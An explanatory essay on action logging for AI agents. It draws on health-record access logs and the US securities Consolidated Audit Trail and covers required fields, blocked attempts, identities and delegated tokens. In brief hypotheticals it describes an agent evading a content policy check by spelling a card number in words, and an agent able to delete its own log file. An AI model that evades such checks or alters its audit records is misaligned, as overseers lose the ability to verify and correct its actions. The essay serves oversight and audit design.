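# What action logging for AI agents can learn from health record and trading audit trails

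## How hospitals, securities markets and AI agents record actions

An audit trail is a record of events in a computer system that an organisation keeps so that someone can later establish who did what. Hospitals keep audit trails of who opens which patient's record. US securities regulators use one that tracks orders to buy and sell shares from the moment a customer places them. Investigators have searched such records for decades, and the people responsible for the records have sometimes neglected or misused them.

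Action logging now also applies to AI agents, which are AI models that act through software tools, such as an email account or a database, with limited human direction. When an agent sends a message to the wrong person or spends money without permission, someone has to find out what happened and who is responsible. They start with whatever the software around the agent recorded.

A log is any list of events that a system writes automatically, and engineers mostly use logs to find out why a program crashed. A log becomes an audit trail when someone keeps it, alone or linked with others, to establish who did what. HHS (2017), the US health department, cites a similar distinction from the US standards agency, in which audit logs record events and audit trails bring together the logs of applications, users and systems.

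### The patient-record access log

When a nurse opens a patient's chart, the hospital's electronic health record system writes an entry on its own. Huilgol, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care*, define the resulting log as the details of every user interaction within the system. They pick out four elements: the viewer, the action, the time and the patient record. An invented entry might look like this:

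```
2026-03-14 09:42:17 | user RN-20417 | viewed medication list | patient 00583126
```

An investigator can learn from this line that somebody with a particular nurse's login looked at one patient's medication list, but not whether the nurse had a reason to look or was still at the keyboard. Huilgol and colleagues point out that such logs can overstate activity when a physician walks away from an open session and understate it when the physician has several windows open. They recommend checking the log against direct observation of clinicians at work.

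Hospitals began collecting these entries for security, and can use them as evidence when disciplining staff such as nurses. Researchers have since found other uses for them, such as studying burnout and measuring how much of their record-keeping clinicians do after hours (about a third, at one academic medical centre).

### The securities audit trail

An order to buy shares is harder to track than a single look at a patient's chart because it moves from one party to another. A customer gives the order to a broker, who may route it to another broker or to an exchange, and someone may change, split or cancel it along the way. The order lifecycle is all the events belonging to one order, from its origin to its execution or cancellation.

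The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is the US database that holds these events for stocks and listed options. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, described its workings in the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), a request for public comment. Brokers and exchanges report each event under their own order identifiers. The operator of the database then joins those identifiers end to end, a method the plan for the CAT compares to a daisy chain, and attaches one common order number to every event in the chain. After that step, an invented entry might read:

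```
2026-03-16 10:15:02.418 | Broker A | routed to Exchange X | buy 500 XYZ at $20.10
customer 7F31C | firm order A-771 | CAT order 904417
```

When the exchange records receiving the same order, its entry would have a different firm number but the same CAT number. The customer appears only as a code. Since January 2026, the CAT has no longer had to collect customer and account details, and a regulator who wants the customer's name must get it from the broker.

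For several decades, regulators sent brokers questionnaires about their trades, known as blue sheets after the colour of the forms. In the late 1980s, as trading volumes climbed, the SEC and the exchanges replaced the paper with a common electronic format. Regulators still had to request the data, and the electronic blue sheets still cover only executed trades. This is a large gap because cancelled orders are central evidence of spoofing, for instance, in which a trader misleads others about supply or demand by placing orders they intend to cancel.

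In August 1996 the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), a self-regulatory body for brokers now called FINRA, settled an SEC enforcement case by agreeing to build a fuller record. This accurate, time-sequenced record of orders and transactions in Nasdaq-listed shares became the Order Audit Trail System. A group of options exchanges accepted a similar obligation in 2000. Each trail covered only its own part of the market, so an investigator following one trader across several venues had to merge data sets that did not always share an identifier. The SEC describes this work as cumbersome and prone to error.

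The SEC proposed Rule 613 as the remedy in 2010 and adopted it in 2012. The adopting release, *Consolidated Audit Trail* (SEC, 2012), required the exchanges and FINRA to submit a plan for a single system, the consolidated audit trail (CAT), covering customers and order events. The SEC approved their plan in November 2016, FINRA retired its older system in September 2021, and the exchanges and FINRA reported on 15 July 2024 that the CAT was fully in place. SIFMA (2026), the securities industry's trade association, says the whole effort took almost 14 years. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs and boost control* (Randall, 2026) reports a proposal of 20 November 2026 to replace Rule 613, the CAT's legal basis, while keeping substantially the same data.

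### The AI agent and its logs

After a person gives an agent an instruction, the agent works in a loop. The model chooses a tool, the surrounding software passes the request to that tool and returns the result, and the model uses the result to choose its next step. A tool call is one such request, with its inputs and result. An agent can also hand part of the job to a second agent, which may use tools from another supplier. The delegation chain is the sequence from the person who gave the instruction, through one or more agents, to the tool that carried it out.

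Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, list what agents already do by these means: they delete files, send messages, issue payments and cross permission boundaries. Their account of the logs is less impressive. Many existing tools record that an agent acted but leave out the details needed to reconstruct the action. One of their examples is a database request, which in a thin log might leave this entry:

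```
2026-03-17 14:05:31 | support-agent | customer_db.query | status: success
```

The record shows that the agent made a request, but an auditor cannot tell from it what the agent asked for or which customers' data came back. The hospital entry above is also short, but it names the patient.

Logs can also omit whole stages of an agent's work. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The log records both actions but omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person approved a reworded version on the second attempt. From the two logged actions alone, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from a retry that got around the policy. Nian and colleagues find that retries, fallbacks, approvals and hand-offs between agents rarely appear as identifiable stages in current logs.

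Integrity, meaning that a record has not changed since it was written or that any change is detectable, is the least supported property. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed offered records that reveal tampering or have cryptographic protection. Their survey is evidence about published methods and tools. Companies' private logs may be better, but outsiders have little way of knowing.

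### Accountability, auditability and auditing

People often use "accountability", "auditability" and "auditing" interchangeably, which matters when they have to decide what to build. For Nian and colleagues, the goal is accountability, which a system achieves when an auditor can tell whether it broke a policy and, if so, who or what was responsible. A system is auditable if it creates and keeps enough evidence for that finding, in a form the auditor can obtain and trust. Auditing is the work of reconstructing events from that evidence, comparing them with the policy and deciding where responsibility lies.

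A hospital's record system is auditable if it logs every access under a personal login and protects the entries. But if the privacy office never looks at those entries, no auditing takes place, and a nurse who reads a neighbour's chart out of curiosity is unlikely to be caught. A privacy office can also spend weeks auditing a log and still be unable to tell who opened a chart, because a whole ward shares one login.

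Nian and colleagues define the result of an audit more exactly, as a verdict with five parts, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). The action under audit is s, c is the context in which it occurred, ν is the finding ("comply" or "violate") under a stated policy, r is the responsible component or chain of responsibility, and σ is the guarantee that nobody has altered the supporting record. In the email example, s is the sending of the message and c includes the blocked first attempt. If the log lacks that attempt, an auditor may be unable to determine ν, however many other events the log contains.

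They conclude from this that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. The claim follows almost directly from their definitions, since they count a system as accountable only if an auditor can reach a verdict from the evidence. A legislature could instead make the company that runs an agent pay for any harm the agent causes, with no need to reconstruct what happened. That would settle who pays, but it would not establish whether anyone broke a rule or which part of its system the company should repair.

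For an engineer, the fourth part of the verdict, r, may be a faulty piece of software, and naming it is a satisfactory end to the inquiry. But a hospital disciplinary board or a securities regulator needs r to be a person or a firm. For them, accountability means being able to determine whether an action broke a rule and who must answer for it, so the chain has to run back to somebody who can answer.

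### The legal duty to log

American hospitals log access because federal law requires it. The Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to "covered entities", such as hospitals and health insurers, and to the contractors that handle patient data for them. It requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic health information. The current text is in *Technical safeguards* on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The audit-controls standard contains little else. It doesn't specify which fields to record or how often to review them, but because it requires hospitals to examine activity as well as record it, a hospital that collects entries and never reads them meets only half of the requirement.

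The government published the rule in February 2003, before most of the systems it now governs existed. Huilgol and colleagues date the broad adoption of electronic records to a federal law of 2009, so vendors were building for a market in which logging was already compulsory. The rule's short text still applies because a proposal to tighten the Security Rule has stalled. According to the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), a post by the trade body for makers of health record systems, the final rule has dropped off the health department's current agenda and is delayed to July 2027 at the earliest.

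Rule 613 is far more specific. According to the SEC's summary, *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*, the exchanges, FINRA and their members must report every quote and order to a central repository, along with each origination, modification, cancellation, routing and execution. Regulators can search this repository without first asking the broker, whereas a hospital keeps its log in-house and decides how to examine it.

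The nearest equivalent for AI is Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify emerging risks and monitor the system in use. In the previous section's terms, this is a requirement for auditability; the article does not itself require anyone to read the log. It also applies only to agents used in ways the Act classes as high-risk, in areas such as hiring, so an agent that books travel may well fall outside it. The requirement is not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

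### People and agents as subjects of a log

Hospital and market audit trails both depend on being able to trace an action to somebody with something to lose, an assumption so ordinary that the rules hardly mention it. HIPAA requires a unique name or number for each user, which can lead an investigator to a nurse with a job and a licence. An order can be traced to a broker whom the SEC can fine. Once investigators have the identifier, they have done most of the work of finding a responsible party.

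An agent's identifier refers to software, so a log that records only the identifier doesn't show who is accountable for the agent's actions. An operator can switch the agent off, but fining it would have no effect. The accountable party is elsewhere in the delegation chain, and might be the employee who gave the instruction, the company that runs the agent, or the supplier of a tool that malfunctioned.

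The name recorded for an agent may be ambiguous. An operator can run a hundred copies of one agent under a single account, each with different instructions, and some systems create agents for one small task and delete them minutes later. Shared logins in a hospital are a lapse that a manager can forbid, but sharing an identity can be a normal part of how agent software runs. The copy that acted may also no longer exist by the time an investigator looks for it.

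Securities markets already have experience recording actions at high speed. The CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024, according to figures the SEC cites, or roughly 611 billion per trading day. The 2016 plan had allowed for 58 billion a day. Regulators have had to search the record with software from the start because it is too large to read line by line. Hospitals offer less guidance on speed, although HIPAA's access standard refers to "persons or software programs" and so already counts a program as a possible user of patient data.

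Hospitals and securities markets offer the least guidance on who should control the log. When a nurse uses a record system, the system writes the log, and the nurse ordinarily cannot edit it. Brokers report their own orders, so a dishonest firm could omit or alter an entry, but the CAT also collects a report from whoever receives a routed order, and the two reports would not match. An AI agent with permission to run commands on a computer may be able to change or delete its own log file if the operator has stored it where the agent can reach it. This could happen without malice, for example when the agent follows a routine instruction to free up disk space.

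## What each record must contain

A log entry is a set of labelled fields, such as the user's login or the time. Anyone who reads the log later has only the fields its designer chose, so the designer has to work out in advance which questions people will ask. In hospitals, the usual question is who looked at a patient's record, and a few fields are enough to answer most of it.

### The core fields in a hospital log

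Cruz-Correia, Boldt and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of the quality of hospital information systems audit trails*, compared the fields that five earlier standards and studies had called for with those they needed for their own research. They classed four fields as essential: the user, the date and time, the patient and the information accessed. Leaving out any one of these can ruin an investigation. If the information accessed is missing, for example, an investigator can't tell a receptionist who checked the time of an appointment from one who read a psychiatric report.

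They classed other fields as important, including the start and end of the user's session, the computer's network address and the reason for changing a record. The network address can expose a shared password by showing when one login is active at two terminals at once. The optional fields include the user's role, the reason for opening a chart and the outcome of the action.

This ranking reflects how often the sources mention each field, which is a rough guide to how much it matters. A US certification body for health software required the outcome field. Without it, an investigator cannot tell whether a nurse opened a restricted chart or was denied access.

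Cruz-Correia and colleagues then checked what hospitals recorded. They approached eight Portuguese hospitals. Five took part, and four of those supplied a total of seven audit trails in 2011 and 2012. Three of the seven trails had all four essential fields, and three had an understandable structure, but only two met both criteria. The four without a clear structure looked mostly like debugging output.

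A trail counted as complete if the fields existed, whether or not the systems had filled them in. In the three complete trails, the systems had filled in 96%, 66% and 40% of the values. The hospitals' systems had plenty of fields, with an average of 26 across the seven trails and 69 in one of them.

Some systems also recorded the same action under different names, such as "logout" and "sign-out", probably because a software update had changed the label. A search for one term will miss the entries under the other.

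The sample is small and old, and Portugal had no law at the time that required hospitals to keep complete audit trails, so the figures are weak evidence about hospitals elsewhere today. But they show that a hospital can switch logging on and still lack the fields it needs. Only one of the hospital IT managers interviewed could recall anyone using a trail. That manager's hospital had wanted to know which emergency doctors were discharging patients without looking at their radiology reports. Answering that question takes all four essential fields.

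### What the user saw

Even a log with all four fields records what the user did but not what was on the screen. *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) includes some rows from the audit log of Epic, a large American health record system. One row shows that a health worker selected the medications tab in a patient's chart at 2:22 a.m., but it doesn't list the medications. If a colleague later changed the list, nobody can tell from this row which version the worker saw.

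Adding more entries with the same fields would not help. Li and colleagues analysed four months of logs from a neonatal intensive care unit, covering 2.8 million actions on the records of 382 patients. That is about 7,400 entries per patient, and each gives the worker, patient, action and time.

Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019) ran into this problem while investigating a failed experiment, as they describe in *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*. A medical group in Massachusetts had sent its primary care physicians electronic alerts about the medication of older patients who had just left hospital. The alerts neither increased office visits nor reduced readmissions, so the researchers wanted to know what the physicians had done with them.

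The researchers could answer part of this from the logs, which recorded who opened each of the 799 alerts and when, to the second. The intended physician opened 627 of them. The researchers could follow what happened next for 616 of those, and in 208 cases the physician went straight on to look at the patient's record.

They also wanted to know how crowded each physician's inbox had been when the alert arrived, since a busy physician might overlook one more message. The system kept no record of past inboxes, so the researchers had to rebuild them:

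1. They collected every message that the physician had received in the year before the alert.
2. They removed the messages that the physician had dealt with or postponed before the date of the alert.
3. They counted what was left, and treated a message as unopened if the log had no entry for its opening by that date.

By this method, a quarter of the alerts had arrived in inboxes that held more than 157 notifications. The count is an estimate because it misses any message that had been waiting for over a year. It was possible only because the system had kept the old messages and the dates on which physicians cleared them. Medication lists pose the same difficulty, according to Amroze and colleagues, because staff add and delete items and the logs do not keep the earlier versions.

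Nobody had documented what many of the log's fields meant, either, so a physician on the team had to perform actions in a simulated patient's chart while a data manager watched which entries appeared. Outsiders can make little use of a field if they have to work out its meaning by experiment.

AI agents raise the same question about what was on the screen, because they act on web pages, documents and database results that may change the next day. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes that each entry list the sources an agent consulted, with a hash of each. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if the data change. An auditor who has a saved copy of a document can use the hash to confirm that the agent read that version. But nobody can recover the document from its hash, so someone still has to keep a copy.

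### Attempts as well as results

Hospital logs are mostly about completed actions, such as opening a chart. In securities markets, some of the most important evidence concerns orders that never led to a trade. Suppose a trader wants to buy 500 shares of XYZ cheaply. An invented record of the trader's orders might read:

```
10:15:02 | order 1 | buy     500 at $20.00 | placed
10:15:04 | order 2 | sell 20,000 at $20.05 | placed
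10:15:06 | order 1 | buy     500 at $20.00 | executed
10:15:07 | order 2 | sell 20,000 at $20.05 | cancelled
```

These orders follow the pattern of spoofing. The large sell order makes it look as though many shares are about to come onto the market. Other traders lower their prices, one of them sells to the trader at $20.00, and the trader cancels the large order a second later.

The electronic blue sheets, which hold only executed trades, would contain only the third line. An investigator would see an ordinary purchase of 500 shares. The blue sheets leave out most of what the customer did, even though they identify the customer in detail. According to the SEC, a blue-sheet report on a customer's trade includes the price, amount and venue, along with the customer's name, address, taxpayer number and employer.

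The Consolidated Audit Trail, by contrast, holds the cancelled orders but need not hold customers' names, so an investigator may need both sources for one case. Even the full sequence of orders does not prove spoofing, since traders often cancel orders for honest reasons. But without the cancelled orders, an investigator would have no reason to suspect it.

An AI agent's counterpart to a cancelled order is an action it proposed but did not complete, perhaps because a policy check blocked it. A log that contains only successful tool calls omits these actions, just as the blue sheets omit cancelled orders.

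### The fields an auditor needs for a verdict

Hospital and trading records suggest some fields that matter, but a designer also needs a way to derive the list for a new system. One way is to start from the audit verdict of Nian and colleagues, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), whose five parts are action, context, compliance, responsibility and integrity. Each part needs its own evidence, so the designer can list the fields that would supply it.

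For the action itself, Nian and colleagues separate two ways in which a log can fail. It may have no entry for an action, or it may have an entry with too little in it. They measure these separately:

- **Action coverage rate** is the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the log at all.
- **Record fidelity** is the share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action, averaged over the recorded actions.

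A log that lists every tool call by name but omits the inputs and results has perfect coverage and almost no fidelity. An operator who reports only that "the system logs every action" has described the log's coverage but not its fidelity.

Low fidelity matters because of what it does to the third part of the verdict, ν. Nian and colleagues allow three results when an auditor checks a policy against a log: "comply", "violate" and ⊥, which stands for undecidable. Their proposition concerns the last of these. Let π be a policy and F<sub>π</sub> the set of fields that an auditor needs in order to check it. Suppose that some field f in F<sub>π</sub> is missing from every entry that could bear on π. Then, for the log L,

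π(L) = ⊥

An auditor can decide π only if the relevant entries together supply every field in F<sub>π</sub>. None of them supplies the required field f, so the auditor cannot decide π. Adding more entries without f would not change this.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a deep result, since it follows almost directly from their definition of a required field. For example, if every refund must be under $500 and have a manager's approval, an auditor can use a log with no approval field to prove that a $900 refund broke the rule, but not that a $300 refund complied. The approval field is therefore needed to prove compliance, though some violations can be proved without it.

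The proposition also covers only what Nian and colleagues call structural policies, which a machine can check from the fields, such as "A person must approve this tool call." It doesn't cover a policy like "Do not disclose information that could identify the customer," because someone has to judge what the text reveals.

### The blocked email in a thin log and a full log

The example of the blocked email, which the agent reworded and sent once a person had approved it, shows how this works in practice. Suppose that the firm has a rule that a person must approve the exact text of every external email before it goes out. A thin log of the run might contain two entries:

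```
14:05:31 | support-agent | customer_db.query | success
14:07:01 | support-agent | send_email        | success
```

A full log of the same run might look like this:

```
14:05:20 | task        | from j.lee: tell customer 4471 about the refund
14:05:31 | db query    | customer 4471: email, refund, card number
14:05:48 | email draft | to kim@client.example | text 9c1e | BLOCKED: card number
14:06:02 | email draft | to kim@client.example | text 51fa | HELD for approval
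14:06:55 | approval    | by m.ortiz            | text 51fa
14:07:01 | email sent  | to kim@client.example | text 51fa | delivered
```

The codes 9c1e and 51fa are shortened hashes of the two versions of the email, which the firm stores elsewhere. The two logs support very different findings:

| Question | From the thin log | From the full log |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent send, and to whom? (s) | An email, with text and recipient unknown | Text 51fa, to kim@client.example |
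| Was this the first attempt? (c) | Unknown | No, a check had blocked an earlier version |
| Did a person approve this text before it went out? (ν) | Undecidable | Yes, at 14:06:55 |
| Who gave the instruction, and who approved the email? (r) | Unknown | j.lee and m.ortiz |
| Has anyone changed the log since? (σ) | Unknown | Unknown without separate protection |

After the instruction, the run contains five relevant actions: the query, the two drafts, the approval and the sending. The thin log records two of them, so its coverage is 40%. The firm could raise this to 100% by adding three short entries that read "email blocked", "email held" and "approval given". The auditor would then know that an approval was given, but no field would connect it to a particular text. Even with every action in the log, the auditor could not tell whether the agent sent the email that Ortiz approved, and so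 could not tell whether the rule was followed.

The full log also has limits. If the agent had got past the check by spelling out the card number in words, the entries would look the same, and someone would have to compare the two stored texts to discover the evasion. Nor can an auditor tell from the log whether Ortiz read the email before approving it, just as the researchers could tell when a physician had opened an alert but not how much of it the physician took in.

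Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, extends the example from one email to a firm's general claim that "a person approves every external email". An auditor could not test that claim because it specifies no period, policy or records. Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March. Each email must fall within a permission that a person approved beforehand and that names the recipient and the hash of the attachment. This rule is exact enough to determine which fields the records need.

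Zhao then applies the rule to several invented emails. For one, the agent's log, the server that issues permissions and the mail gateway all show the same recipient and hash, so the auditor can find that the email complied. For another, the agent's entry names no permission and lacks the identifier that would link it to the other systems, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour. Zhao finds this email "undecidable". Reporting a violation would be a mistake, because the permission may have existed without appearing in any surviving record.

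Missing fields can therefore hurt an honest firm as well as protect a dishonest one. One proven exception refutes the firm's claim about March, but confirming the claim takes evidence about every email. If the log has no field linking approvals to emails, a firm whose staff properly approved every email still cannot prove it.

### Fields in current agent log formats

No format for agent logs has settled these questions, and the candidates differ considerably in purpose and standing. Many developers already trace their software with OpenTelemetry, an open-source toolkit that records each operation as a "span". Bindschaedler and colleagues class its spans with the tools that help operators debug failures. Such tools are designed on the assumption that the same party writes and reads the records and has no motive to change them. That assumption is reasonable for debugging, but much less so when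 the operator is a party to the dispute.

Their own Agent Flight Recorder has eight fields for each action:

- the action that the model proposed
- the policy checks and their results
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the sources that the agent consulted
- the versions of the code involved
- the agent that delegated the task, if there was one

Because the proposed action and the executed command have separate fields, the log would clearly show a blocked email. Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a test on synthetic data, every result of a structured query about policy checks was relevant, compared with roughly one in 77 results of a plain text search for the same events (a precision of 0.013). The recorder is a research prototype of about 1,500 lines of code, so these results show that the design can work but are little evidence of how it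 would perform in a large company.

Two broader lists overlap with this one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording each call's purpose, inputs and outputs, the rule that the policy check matched, the approval status and the state of the delegation chain at that moment. According to the paper, the links that show which earlier data influenced an action take the most resources to record and search. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further and recommends logging the agent's reasoning, including plans that it rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave reasoning out. Both lists are recommendations, and neither defines a file format that two companies could use to exchange records.

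*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) does define one. Sharif submitted it in March 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Every entry must have eleven fields, including the time, the agent and its version, the session, the type of action and its details, and the outcome. The permitted outcomes include "denied", for an action that a policy check blocked, and "escalated", for one that went to a human or a higher-ranking agent. The format would therefore record the blocked attempt in the email example. It has no required field for a person's approval, but an optional field covers cases where a human intervened.

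To protect privacy, Sharif's format prohibits raw inputs and outputs in the audit record. The entry for a tool call contains a single hash of all the parameters. An auditor who already has the complete email can check it against the hash, but cannot read the recipient's address from the entry. The auditor therefore cannot check even a simple rule such as "no emails outside the firm" from the audit trail alone. Sharif allows operators to keep the raw data in a separate system with its own access controls, linked by the entry's identifier. An auditor can then check the rule, but only while both records still exist.

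The proposal has little formal weight. It is an individual draft that no IETF working group had adopted, and the March version was set to expire on 29 September 2026. The IETF says in its standard notice that such drafts should be cited only as work in progress.

A rival text, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), has more institutional support. It sets out how agents should prove their identity and obtain permission to act. Engineers from Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and the identity company Okta helped write it. An IETF working group adopted the draft, and a successor replaced it in September 2026. The successor is still a draft and creates no legal duty.

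According to Zhao, the successor draft lists seven minimum fields for an audit record. They include the action that the agent requested but not the details that determine its effect, so a "send_email" entry could omit the recipient and still meet the minimum. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, asks developers to log those details, and Zhao suggests adding them to the minimum.

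## Identifying who acted and on whose authority

The full log of the blocked email shows that the instruction came from the account j.lee and the approval of the text came from m.ortiz. An investigator still has to establish who was using each account. Computer systems tie accounts to people through authentication, a check such as a password or fingerprint that only the right person should be able to pass. Even when the check works, the person may have acted on somebody else's instructions, so an investigator also needs to know whose authority they had.

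### Shared logins in hospitals

A hospital log entry identifies a particular nurse only if nobody else uses that nurse's login. In *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records*, Hassidim, Korach and colleagues tried to measure how often medical staff share logins. From January 2014 to January 2015, they sent a four-question survey in Hebrew to healthcare staff they worked with and posted it in Facebook groups for medical workers. The survey asked respondents whether anyone had ever shared a password with them, because people may be reluctant to admit giving away their own.

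Of the 299 people who answered, 220 (73.6%) said yes. The 171 who gave a number had received an average of 4.75 colleagues' credentials, with a maximum of 25. All 45 medical residents in the survey had used or at least received a colleague's login, compared with 38 of the 66 nurses.

The reasons had more to do with administration than with curiosity about patients. Among interns, 83% said they had needed the system for their work but had no account, compared with 33% of other respondents. Many also had accounts with too few permissions. Only 10% of nurses reported having no account. Hassidim and colleagues suggest that hospitals are slow to register junior staff, who may change departments as often as every week, whereas nurses' duties are defined well enough for hospitals to set permissions that match them.

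These figures probably don't give the true rate of sharing. Only 12% of the roughly 2,500 people who saw the survey responded, and they may have done so because the subject already interested them. The question also covered a respondent's whole career, so the answers don't show what share of log entries carry the wrong name, which an investigator would most like to know.

Other studies do suggest that the practice is common. In a survey of medical students in Spain, *The role of undergraduate medical students training in respect for patient confidentiality*, 59.2% had opened patient records with a health professional's credentials. Interviews may understate how common it is. Most of the hospital staff interviewed for *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* denied sharing logins, but five members of the support team said it happened.

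A physician in the interview study described how a colleague might phone to ask whether a patient can have a certain medicine, and how the physician, busy elsewhere, might say to just fix it. If the colleague then enters the order under the physician's login, the log shows who authorized the order but not who entered it. If the dose turns out to be wrong, an investigator would need to know both.

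If someone leaves a workstation logged in, a colleague can create the same false entry without anyone sharing a password. This is harder to detect than password sharing, because the colleague uses the same terminal as well as the same login. Logging users out after a few idle minutes reduces the opportunity, but they then have to log in more often.

Stricter checks can backfire too. Hassidim and colleagues warn that staff may leave smart cards for one another just as they share passwords, and that fingerprint readers may drive them back to paper. They propose letting any user take a single action with full permissions, while the system alerts a senior physician or security officer. An intern could then act in an emergency under their own name.

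### Following a customer across brokers

In securities markets, one person can hold accounts at several brokers, each with its own account numbers. A regulator looking for spoofing has to recognise that the accounts belong to the same customer. A tax number would link them, but a database holding the tax numbers of millions of investors would be a valuable target for thieves.

The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan* (2026), an order approving changes to the Consolidated Audit Trail, describes how the CAT gets around this:

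1. The broker puts the customer's social security number, or other US taxpayer number, through a fixed formula. The result is an interim value, the transformed identifier (TID).
2. The broker sends the TID to an isolated subsystem of the CAT, separately from its other information about the customer. The tax number stays with the broker.
3. The subsystem looks up the TID. If it is new, the subsystem transforms it a second time to create a CAT customer identifier, which the broker never learns. If it is already on file, the customer keeps the existing identifier.
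4. The CAT links the identifier to the broker's code for the account, and adds it to the orders from that account.

Because all brokers use the same formula, the same tax number gives the same TID everywhere. For the customer in the earlier example, the invented records might be:

```
Broker A | account A-5512 | tax number -> TID e81f -> customer 7F31C
Broker B | account B-0907 | tax number -> TID e81f -> customer 7F31C
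```

If this customer buys shares through Broker A while placing deceptive sell orders through Broker B, a search for 7F31C will find both the purchases and the sell orders. To learn the customer's name, the regulator gives either broker the account code and asks who holds the account.

Although the CAT holds no tax numbers, a thief could recover them from the stored TIDs because the formula is fixed. The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, told the SEC that there are only a billion possible social security numbers, so anyone who obtained the TIDs could put every number through the formula and look for matches. It wanted the CAT to delete each TID after creating the customer identifier. The exchanges replied that the subsystem needs the stored TID to match a returning customer to an existing identifier. Without it, the same account at the same broker would get a new identifier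 with every report. The SEC sided with the exchanges, noting that the TIDs are kept in an isolated database that few staff can access.

The method works less well for foreign customers, who may have no US tax number. Brokers use a government-issued identity number instead, and one person may have several:

```
Broker A | passport number    -> TID 40bd -> customer 2C90A
Broker B | national ID number -> TID c77e -> customer 91D4F
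```

If a trader buys through Broker A and places deceptive orders through Broker B, the two sets of orders appear to come from unrelated customers. Software that checks each customer separately for spoofing would miss the scheme.

Regulators could once have spotted the match from the customer's name, address and year of birth, but the SEC's order removed those details from the CAT. The SEC acknowledges that this could delay "swift and covert" action to protect US markets. It expects that telling brokers which identity number to use will reduce the problem, and the CAT still marks foreign customers' trades. But a search on 2C90A will not lead to 91D4F, so the regulator may have to contact many brokers to find out whether the customer has other accounts, and it can do that only once it has a suspect.

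Foreign companies also depend on this process. Of the 143,793 foreign legal entities in the CAT's customer records, 107,503 had neither a US employer number nor the international identifier for legal entities. The exchanges told the SEC that all of them still have a CAT customer identifier, and that they expect regulators to keep following these companies' trading across brokers.

The identifier's future is uncertain. In 2025 the exchanges asked for comments on abolishing it to save money, but did not formally propose it. Brokers feared that without it, regulators would send them more requests for customer data. In its 2026 concept release, the SEC asks for other ways to follow a customer across brokers and asks separately about customers outside the United States.

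### Agents that borrow an identity

AI agents have revived the shared password. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post of August 2026 from the US standards agency, people commonly give agents their own logins because it is a quick way to connect them to data and services. Suppose that Lee lets the support agent use Lee's email account. The log might then read:

```
14:07:01 | j.lee | email sent | to kim@client.example
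```

The entry would be the same if Lee had typed the email, so Lee cannot use the log to prove that the agent sent it, and the firm cannot use the log to disprove a false claim that the agent did. Security engineers call the missing property non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that people cannot credibly deny what they did. The firm also cannot search for everything the agent has done, or cut off the agent's access without locking Lee out.

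When an agent uses an employee's login, the log doesn't show that the agent acted. Many firms instead give software a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. If forty employees use the support agent through one such account, the log entry will show that the agent sent the email but not which employee authorised it.

Programs often identify themselves to a service with an API key, which works like a long password. In a post, NIST points out that a key does not prove identity, because anyone with a copy can use it. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates the agent.

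### The identities worth recording

An agent's action usually involves several parties, and each can be the source of a problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a September 2026 survey of 89 sources, arranges them in five layers of authority: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents, and the tools. The version of the AI model has no layer because a model version cannot grant or hold permission. But an engineer who wants to know whether other agents will repeat a mistake needs it, so it belongs in the record:

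| Identity | Invented example | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | j.lee | Who asked for the work |
| Deploying organisation | Example Ltd | Who chose the tools and set the limits |
| Agent instance | support-agent, copy 38 | Which copy acted, and on which instructions |
| Model version | model 4.1 | Which other agents may share the fault |
| Tool | mail-gateway, version 2 | What carried out the action |

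Each sub-agent needs its own instance identifier. Each tool also needs an exact name, because agents can use a great many of them. The survey cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

How long an agent's identity should last is still an open question. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask whether the details that identify an agent should be fixed or change with each task. Investigators can use both kinds. A lasting name such as "support-agent" lets them connect months of behaviour, while a number for each running copy lets them pick out the one run that went wrong from a hundred others at the same moment. The firm must never reuse a copy's number, or investigators won't be able to tell the two runs apart in the log.

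### How a delegated credential works

A firm can avoid passing passwords around by issuing tokens. A token is a short, digitally signed statement of what its holder may do. When Lee gives the support agent a job, the firm's login server issues a token that names both of them and sets limits on the job. If the support agent hands the email to a second agent, it exchanges the token for a new one that adds the second agent's name and allows no more than the original did. By the time the request reaches the mail gateway, the token might contain:

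```
on behalf of: j.lee, Example Ltd
agent:        support-agent, copy 38
passed to:    email-agent, copy 112
allowed:      send email to kim@client.example
expires:      14:15
```

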